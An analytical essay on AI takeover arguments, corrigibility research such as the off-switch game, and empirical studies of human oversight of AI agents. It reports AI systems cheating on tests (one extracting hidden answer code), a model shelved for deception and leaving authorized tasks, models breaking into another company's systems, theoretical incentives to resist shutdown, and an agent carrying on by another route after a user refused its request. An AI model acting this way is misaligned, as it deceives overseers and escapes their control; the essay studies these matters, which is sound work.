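The best-known argument that an intelligent system *would* act against us comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His case, which he developed in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), has roughly these steps:

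1. Some future AI system will be far better than people at finding means to ends.
2. A system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
3. Whatever its final goal, such a system would usually do better by protecting itself, keeping its goal unchanged, improving its abilities and acquiring resources.
4. People would be in the way, and the more intelligent side would win.
5. So such a system would probably be disastrous unless its makers gave it a goal that suits us.

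Bostrom calls the second step the orthogonality thesis. His usual example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Legg and Hutter's score likewise rewards success whatever the goal is. The thesis seems right about what is possible, but it doesn't show what is likely. A brilliant chemist could want to poison a city, but very few do. Developers also train systems for particular behaviour rather than picking their goals at random, and the important question is how often training produces something else.

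The third step is known as instrumental convergence, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off. That reason is weaker when the task is small, because a system that has to write one report by five o'clock gains almost nothing from seizing a data centre.

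Bostrom answers that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might go on using resources to check. This assumes that the system will use any amount of resources for a tiny gain in certainty. Current agents often stop too soon instead. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents writing research papers gave up on their main aims early and left more than half their budget unspent.

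The five steps also depend on an unstated assumption that the system has a final goal. A route planner can find the means to reach any destination someone supplies without having a goal of its own. Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires only this kind of means-ends reasoning, not a final goal.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument fails because "intelligence" changes meaning between steps. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they argue that the first step needs general intelligence, the kind people have, because only that would let a machine escape our control. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. The second step needs a narrower, instrumental intelligence that takes goals as given. A machine with general intelligence might therefore reconsider the paperclips, and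 Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect a machine with only instrumental intelligence to outwit humanity. They accept that people could still do serious damage by designing or using such a machine badly.

In *AI, Orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon Instrumental vs General Intelligence Distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a machine could be able to reflect on its goals and still keep them. When the paperclip machine considers adopting a different goal, it has to judge the change by some standard. The standard it has is the number of paperclips, so it would reject a goal that meant giving them up.

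Häggström is more convincing here. People can understand a moral code thoroughly without adopting it, as historians of religion often do. The first step requires instrumental skill across many domains, including persuasion and computer security, but not obviously the ability to question goals. Such skill is much closer to intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it than to a chess program's ability. If "intelligence" has that meaning in both steps, the argument no longer equivocates.

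But his reply doesn't show that a real system would behave like the paperclip machine. People often have several vague goals that conflict, and they sometimes change their minds after reflection. A system that learned from human writing might do the same. Müller and Cannon's distinction is still a useful warning against citing a high score on a planning test as evidence that a machine could take over the world.

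### Whether intelligence can explode

Many versions of the first step rely on an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Chollet argued against this idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), two years before he published his definition of intelligence.

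Chollet mainly argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works with a body, an environment and a culture, and a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well. Most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so improving a single brain soon runs into limits outside it. He points to science as a system that already improves itself. It has far more researchers and better instruments than it had a century ago, but in his view it advances at a roughly steady pace because discoveries get harder to make.

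Yudkowsky answered within days in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that human brains work far better than chimpanzee brains across a huge variety of situations, including ones evolution never prepared us for, such as walking on the Moon. In his view, situations share enough structure for a better brain to help in most of them. He also argued that science is a poor test of the loop Good described, because scientists have not used their discoveries to redesign their own brains.

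Yudkowsky shows that a more intelligent mind can do better in nearly every situation, which refutes the claim that intelligence is *only* situational. Chollet shows that such a mind may still have to wait for experiments, computers and other people. These bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion, but they don't limit how capable machines can become.

There is now some evidence about this feedback loop. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which found that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic twice as fast. A doubling is a large effect, and it counts against the view that the feedback would be negligible. An intelligence explosion would require the speed-up to keep growing with each generation of models, which a single estimate can't show. Bostrom's argument could hold without an explosion if machines became far more capable than us over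 30 years of ordinary progress, though people would have more time to notice problems.

### Intelligence without agency

If the danger comes from systems with lasting goals, developers could try to build intelligence without such goals. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed one way to do this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might design a bridge and another check it. Together, the services could do everything that people imagine a superintelligent agent doing, including developing new services, without any single system that has lasting goals.

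Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world rather than acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes how one part would generate theories to account for data and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The Scientist AI could also act as a guard on other systems by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and allowing the action only if that chance was low enough.

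Both proposals are reasonable evidence that intelligence can exist without agency, but they are less convincing as forecasts. The writer Gwern Branwen made the economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act on it, so a competitor that lets its system act will be faster and cheaper. Branwen adds that agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

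Branwen's prediction has held up well so far. The leading companies now sell coding and computer-use agents, and OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Turning an adviser into an agent is also easy, because a short program can repeatedly prompt a model for the next step and carry it out. A developer's decision not to build an agent therefore protects people only if customers can't easily turn its model into one.

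Drexler's picture still partly holds, however. Most of those agents work on a task that someone gave them and stop when it is finished, which is closer to a bounded service than to a paperclip machine. Customers also push for systems that carry out their goals, and hardly anyone wants to pay for a system with goals of its own.

### Ability and conduct in 2026

Evidence about what systems would do has to come from observing them, and in 2026 their behavior often did not match their ability. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic agent harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so the cheating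 made its ability hard to measure.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI judged that the model's conduct ruled out releasing it, whatever its abilities. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

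That later model did best in a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December. Across 25 scenarios, these were the shares of runs in which models cheated:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 score within 3 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-3, but Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often. If those rates held at a company that ran a thousand tasks a day, it would have to catch about 8 cases of cheating a day with GPT-6.2 and 41 with Fable 5.2. The rates may not hold, since 25 scenarios can't cover everything a customer might ask for, and METR believes that a test's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

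Two of the strongest models available cheated least, so the table doesn't support the idea that more intelligent systems behave worse, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes systems behave well either. OpenAI's models went from METR's highest cheating rate in June to Gray Swan's lowest in December, with a shelved model in between, which suggests that a developer's training and release decisions matter a great deal.

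Cheating is also weaker evidence than Bostrom's argument needs, because none of these results shows a model with a lasting goal of its own. A model that steals the answer to a test is using a forbidden method to pursue a goal someone gave it. But an agent that fakes a result can still do real harm while pursuing the task its user assigned.

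## Arguments for keeping humans in the loop

If an agent fakes even a few results in a thousand, its owner has good reason to check its work. Requiring a person to approve every decision before it takes effect is a much bigger step, and people defend it on different grounds. Some think that people can do things the machine can't. Others think that nobody can describe what they want well enough to let a machine pursue it unchecked, or that someone must be accountable for the decision however good the machine is. Better machines weaken the first argument but hardly affect the one about accountability.

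### Competence

The most familiar argument treats a person as cover for the system's weaknesses:

1. Some of the decisions a system faces require an ability that it lacks or can't use reliably.
2. An available person has that ability.
3. That person can use it in time to change the outcome.
4. The mistakes the person catches would cost more than the delay and the mistakes the person adds.
5. So a person should approve the system's decisions.

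The argument from incomplete knowledge is a version of this, in which the missing ability is judgement in unforeseen cases.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where human checks may have prevented a disaster. In 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared separate warning systems. They didn't need to be brilliant to catch the error, because they had a second source of evidence and the authority to wait for it.

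The premises of this argument can stop being true. A grandmaster who overrules a modern chess program will nearly always choose a worse move, so requiring human approval of every move would lose games. Automated share trading can also happen in milliseconds, too fast for a person to supervise each trade. Because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, the premises will probably fail for some tasks years before they fail for others.

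Some arguments for human oversight rely on people having abilities that the system lacks. How soon they fail depends on the definition of intelligence. If a system got full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, an ordinary well-educated adult would have no mental ability that it lacked, though a surgeon or a tax lawyer still might. A system that met the definition in OpenAI's charter would outperform people at most economically valuable work, but people could still be better at the rest. An efficient learner, in Chollet's sense, might need help in its first week on a job and none by its second month. A Legg–Hutter score adds up performance across many environments, so a high score wouldn't show where the system was weak or who could make up for the weakness.

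"It isn't AGI yet" is therefore a poor reason to require human approval. Naming the missing ability and the person who has it is better, because someone can then check every few months whether the AI still lacks that ability.

### Machines that achieve our objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that even highly capable machines need human oversight, because the better a machine is at pursuing the wrong objective, the more harm it does.

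In slides from 2020, Russell traces the problem to how AI researchers defined intelligence. People are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same standard to machines. Someone then has to give the machine its objectives, but nobody can specify them completely and correctly. Russell's example is a social media algorithm designed to maximize clicks. It can learn what people want to read, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict.

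Russell's remedy is to build machines that achieve *our* objectives instead of *theirs*. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* calls such machines "beneficial". "Beneficial" isn't a rival definition of intelligence, since a machine could score very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure without being beneficial at all.

Our objectives are in our heads, so a machine meant to pursue them has to find out what they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

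The argument for oversight then runs as follows:

1. A machine that pursues goals can be wrong about what people want.
2. What a person approves or forbids is evidence of what people want.
3. That evidence is usually worth more than it costs to get.
4. So a machine that might be wrong should ask before it acts, and should let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into mathematics, with Russell as a co-author. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U may be negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what U is. It has three choices:

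- It can act at once, perhaps by disabling its off switch, and get U.
- It can switch itself off and get 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.

A person who always judges correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, so it can never expect to do worse than by deciding alone. If it thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, it expects to do strictly better, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

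Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The expected results are:

acting at once = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

asking a person who never errs = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the robot loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones:

asking a person who errs = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

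Asking is worse than acting once 9 − 11e falls below 7, which happens when e is more than 2/11, or about 18 per cent. That limit changes a great deal with the robot's confidence and with what is at stake:

| Chance the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Acting at once | Asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
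| 99% | 200 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 17% |

The more reliable a machine is, therefore, the fewer mistakes we should tolerate from the people overseeing it, unless the possible harm grows as well. This is a quantitative version of the argument from competence. It also suggests that approval rules should depend on how bad an error would be as well as how often the machine is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. They say it would be irresponsible, for example, to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They also found that a robot completely certain of what a person wants has no reason to defer to someone who might err. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because the robot would then be useless.

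### What the game assumes

The game shows why a machine that already has the goal of helping should ask. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing AI that accepts correction, points out that building a machine with that goal is itself a difficult open problem. The proof therefore does little to address concerns about machines with other goals.

Even a well-meaning machine may ignore people if its designers make a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that errors in how programmers describe the possible human preferences can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, give a homely example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI might decide that they are just unwilling to admit how plain their tastes are. (CIRL, or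 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game.)

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that human error is enough to break the guarantee. In one of his examples, an assistant is 90 per cent sure that its user would like a certain hotel, and the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. That is a low threshold, given that people mishear questions, change their minds and lie about what they want.

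Neth argues that the assistant is right not to ask in that case only if its starting beliefs are reasonable, and designers will probably find it as hard to get those right as to specify the goal. In the earlier example, suppose the robot believes its action is good 90 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50 per cent, and the person errs 20 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that asking is worth 6.8 and acting 7, so it acts. In fact, acting loses 5 on average, while asking would have gained 2. This seems to me the most serious problem with the game, because the robots that most need correcting are those that wrongly think they don't need it.

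Asking also has drawbacks. In the first example, even a person who never errs adds only 2, so the robot should go ahead without asking if an interruption subtracts more than that. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless. They also found that a robot planning for many more rounds may stay on after a shutdown command, because it could find a better action later. Adding a "wait" option fixes this, since the person can then reject one proposal without shutting the robot down.

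The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code was written for the old system or the new one, and the two can't share what they know. The payoffs are:

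| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which yields 1 on average. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average is 1.75. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, so the assistant does better by not asking about it, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make it best for the AI to ask less. A company that gives its supervisors better dashboards therefore can't assume that its agents will consult them more.

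### Building deference in

Some researchers would rather not rely on the machine's calculation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that outranks the task, and proves that this works in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. The machine then has a reason to wait even when it is confident, which seems to be what is needed in Neth's example. But it would also wait when the person is wrong, so somebody still has to decide how much good work to give up to keep control.

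One training method makes agents indifferent to how long they run, so they have no reason to resist shutdown. In a simple game, such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, even when the longer run would earn it far more coins. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this kind of loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is always worth accepting.

Thorstad argues that expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown requires further assumptions. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but an agent may also care about human wishes, and an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something horrible in the street but drops it when told. The dog isn't perfectly obedient, but "he will not eat me". The comparison shows that imperfect obedience needn't be catastrophic, but not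 that future AI systems will resemble the dog, since people have had thousands of years to breed dogs that get on with them.

Russell's argument depends only partly on a definition of intelligence. It applies to systems that pursue goals, the ones Legg and Hutter's definition covers, but it doesn't require any particular level of intelligence, because a machine can be wrong about what people want whether it is stupid or brilliant. The argument would not apply to a machine that knew our preferences perfectly and also knew everything relevant that we know. Otherwise, it supports having the machine ask people when it is unsure or the stakes are high, which is much less than having a person approve everything.

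### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes about facts or preferences:

1. When a decision seriously affects people, they are owed an explanation, a chance to object and someone who can put things right.
2. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system or make it pay compensation, so it can't take on those duties.
3. It is fair to hold people responsible for a decision only if they had a real chance to influence it.
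4. So some person must have a real chance to influence such decisions.

None of these premises is about intelligence. A further claim, about legitimacy, is that some decisions should come from a person even if a machine would reach the same result. A sentencing program might be more consistent than any judge, but a defendant could still reasonably want to face someone who has to justify the sentence in public.

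Not everyone would want a human to decide. A job applicant who has met prejudiced interviewers might prefer the machine. A right to a human decision that people can waive seems better to me than a rule that imposes one. European data protection law partly takes this approach. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for a human to intervene.

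The third premise causes the most difficulty. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns and adapts so much that nobody controls it enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) tries to narrow the gap with a thought experiment. A fully automated factory builds cars, but only after a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint.

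The person didn't choose the new design and couldn't have predicted it. Calderonio still holds that the robots didn't decide anything, because they were carrying out a process they couldn't refuse to start. The person chose to start a system known to adapt, and could foresee that it might go wrong. By the same reasoning, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is to blame if it kills the wrong person.

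Calderonio points out that people can choose not to act on a trigger, as when someone woken by an alarm clock stays in bed. He thinks a program given a random ability to refuse would still be different, because the refusal would come from the programmer. He concludes that current AI may be general but has no agency. Several of the definitions of AGI he reviews treat agency as part of general intelligence, so whether such a system could be an AGI depends on the definition.

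A company can be responsible for what its AI systems do even if those systems are agents. Employers often have to answer for what their employees do, although employees are agents and can refuse to start work. Even if OpenAI's models had been agents in the fullest sense when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI would still have owed Hugging Face an explanation.

The Start Button Problem also supports less oversight than it may seem to, because if pressing the button is enough to make someone responsible, nobody needs to approve what happens afterwards. It can be hard to say who pressed the button when a scheduled program starts one agent and that agent starts fifty more. The thought experiment shows that a person usually started the chain, but not that this person understood enough to deserve all the blame.

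### Full autonomy and the price of approval

Two papers from 2025 argue that nobody should build fully autonomous AI, but they define "fully autonomous" differently. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits people have set. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that rewrote its own restrictions to finish an assigned task would be fully autonomous under the first definition but not necessarily under the second.

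Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, products and marketing to compare the benefits and risks of giving AI agents more control. They found that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can save its owner time but can also empty the account. They found "no clear benefit" in the final step to full autonomy. They accept semi-autonomous systems, but say that even an AGI should remain under some human control. They did not count accidents, so their review can't show how fast the risks grow or whether a particular safeguard is enough.

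Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments, including existential risk, bias, cheating to earn rewards, security flaws, job losses and blind trust. They reject any time limit on their position because, they say, some of these arguments will never expire. It is hard to accept that this is true of all twelve. Better engineering could reduce cheating and security flaws, and human supervisors have biases of their own. The argument from responsibility, which isn't among the twelve, has the best claim to be permanent.

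They also answer six counterarguments, one of which is that people are a bottleneck. This objection is stronger than they allow. An implanted defibrillator has to shock a failing heart within seconds, and a patient whose device waited for a doctor's approval might die. Staffing is a problem even when nothing is urgent. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one, the company needs more than 60 people reviewing for eight hours a day. With fewer people, either the decisions wait or the reviews get shorter, and a ten-second review may add very little.

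Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. This concern is reasonable for work in general, but it would not persuade someone waiting for an ambulance that humans should stay in the loop.

The defibrillator is still consistent with the argument from responsibility, because a cardiologist chose the settings, a manufacturer tested the device, and both can be asked to explain a bad shock. People can set limits before a decision is made and reverse some decisions on appeal. Approval in advance makes most sense when a decision is hard to reverse and there is time to think, as with a prison sentence. How much a reviewer contributes in practice has to be tested separately, by experiment.

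### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. That category depends mainly on what a system is for, so nobody applying the Act has to decide whether a system is generally intelligent. It includes AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts, with exceptions for some minor tasks. It also includes AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. A simple statistical model that ranks job applicants can therefore need human oversight under Article 14, while a superhuman chess program doesn't.

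Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
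- stop it safely

The provider builds some human oversight measures into the system and leaves others to the organization using it. That organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of this oversight puts a human on the loop, since the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule in areas such as policing and border control.

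Some arguments about definitions still apply to the Act. It requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy as well as its risks and context, so someone has to assess autonomy. Its separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models depend on capability. Tying oversight to listed uses also leaves gaps. An agent that deletes a company's customer database while tidying files could do great harm without being in a high-risk category. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a test environment, which is not one of the listed uses.

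Article 14 and the other high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. A company can therefore sell hiring software in the EU without meeting Article 14 until December 2027, however capable the software becomes.

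## How well human oversight works

A law such as Article 14 can require people to oversee an AI system but can't ensure that they do it well. The argument from competence depends on the reviewer catching enough mistakes to justify the delay, and the argument from responsibility depends on the reviewer having a real chance to influence the decision. Researchers have tested both assumptions on doctors, programmers and members of the public. The results are mostly poor when the person's job is to approve an answer a machine has already produced.

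### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons. In over 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

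People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, then, an organization would have got better results by using only the stronger performer.

Combinations did help when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

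| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Combinations of people and AI did better when creating something, such as a text or an image, than when choosing between fixed options, although the gain on creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

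Those studies mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human audit covered only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches the 2024 result, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

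Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with their usual resources, but no better than the AI did alone.

This is a problem for the argument from competence, because human reviewers add most on tasks they do better than the machine, and there are fewer of these every year. However, these experiments mostly measured average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy could still be worth having if they caught the one mistake in a thousand that would kill someone. Whether they would catch it depends on how well people detect errors in a machine's work.

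### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

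Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given a set containing errors scored 73.3 per cent. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and their training had warned them about it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

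The sources strongly influenced which answers the doctors gave up. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and a doctor whom the AI had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Still, developers often add citations so that people can check an AI's answers, and here the citations seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing.

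Well-timed warnings can help people catch AI mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three other AI models, so the doctors' improvement in catching ChatGPT's mistakes depended partly on other AI.

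### Approval fatigue

Doctors in these trials considered only a few cases. Someone supervising an AI agent may get hundreds of requests a day and stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers programmed with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked their permission to run commands. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

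An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful on their own projects. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check blocks harmless ones. Even so, the bias would have to be very large for 13.6 per cent to be reassuring.

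Supervisors miss dangerous requests partly because such requests are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A more reliable agent therefore makes its supervisor's job harder, because rarer mistakes are easier to miss.

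People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. That figure depends on what counts as a mistake, since one of the seven was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many travellers would want.

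Yan's study gives some evidence that asking people for approval less often, an obvious remedy for fatigue, does not automatically make their answers more careful. One group could set standing rules in advance, such as "never" for deleting things, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action individually. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. They felt no less in control. Yan added people to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

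### What users of agents do

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. In the off-switch example, asking a person first stopped being worthwhile once that person erred about 18 per cent of the time. If a reviewer in that example approved 97 per cent of good actions and 86 per cent of bad ones, asking would be worth 7.0, the same as acting at once.

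The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. It makes sense that they reject commands less often, since most are probably harmless, but plans are also easier to judge. A plan describes what the agent will do in words the user understands, whereas the effects of a command can be hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the request gave the user too little information. For example, someone who approves running a setup script also approves whatever is inside it. In another 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval.

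Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, people approved fewer individual steps as they gained experience but interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent of sessions among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. These people have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and interrupting it (on the loop). Their interruptions suggest that they are still watching, but don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

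Refusing a request may not stop an AI agent. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by a different route. If a user means to reject the whole idea, a permission system that only controls individual commands can't enforce that decision.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That division seems sensible, provided people get few enough of those requests to read them properly.

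### Loss of skill

A supervisor who catches errors well today may get worse at it if the AI now does the work that kept them in practice. The World Economic Forum calls this *The oversight paradox* (2026).

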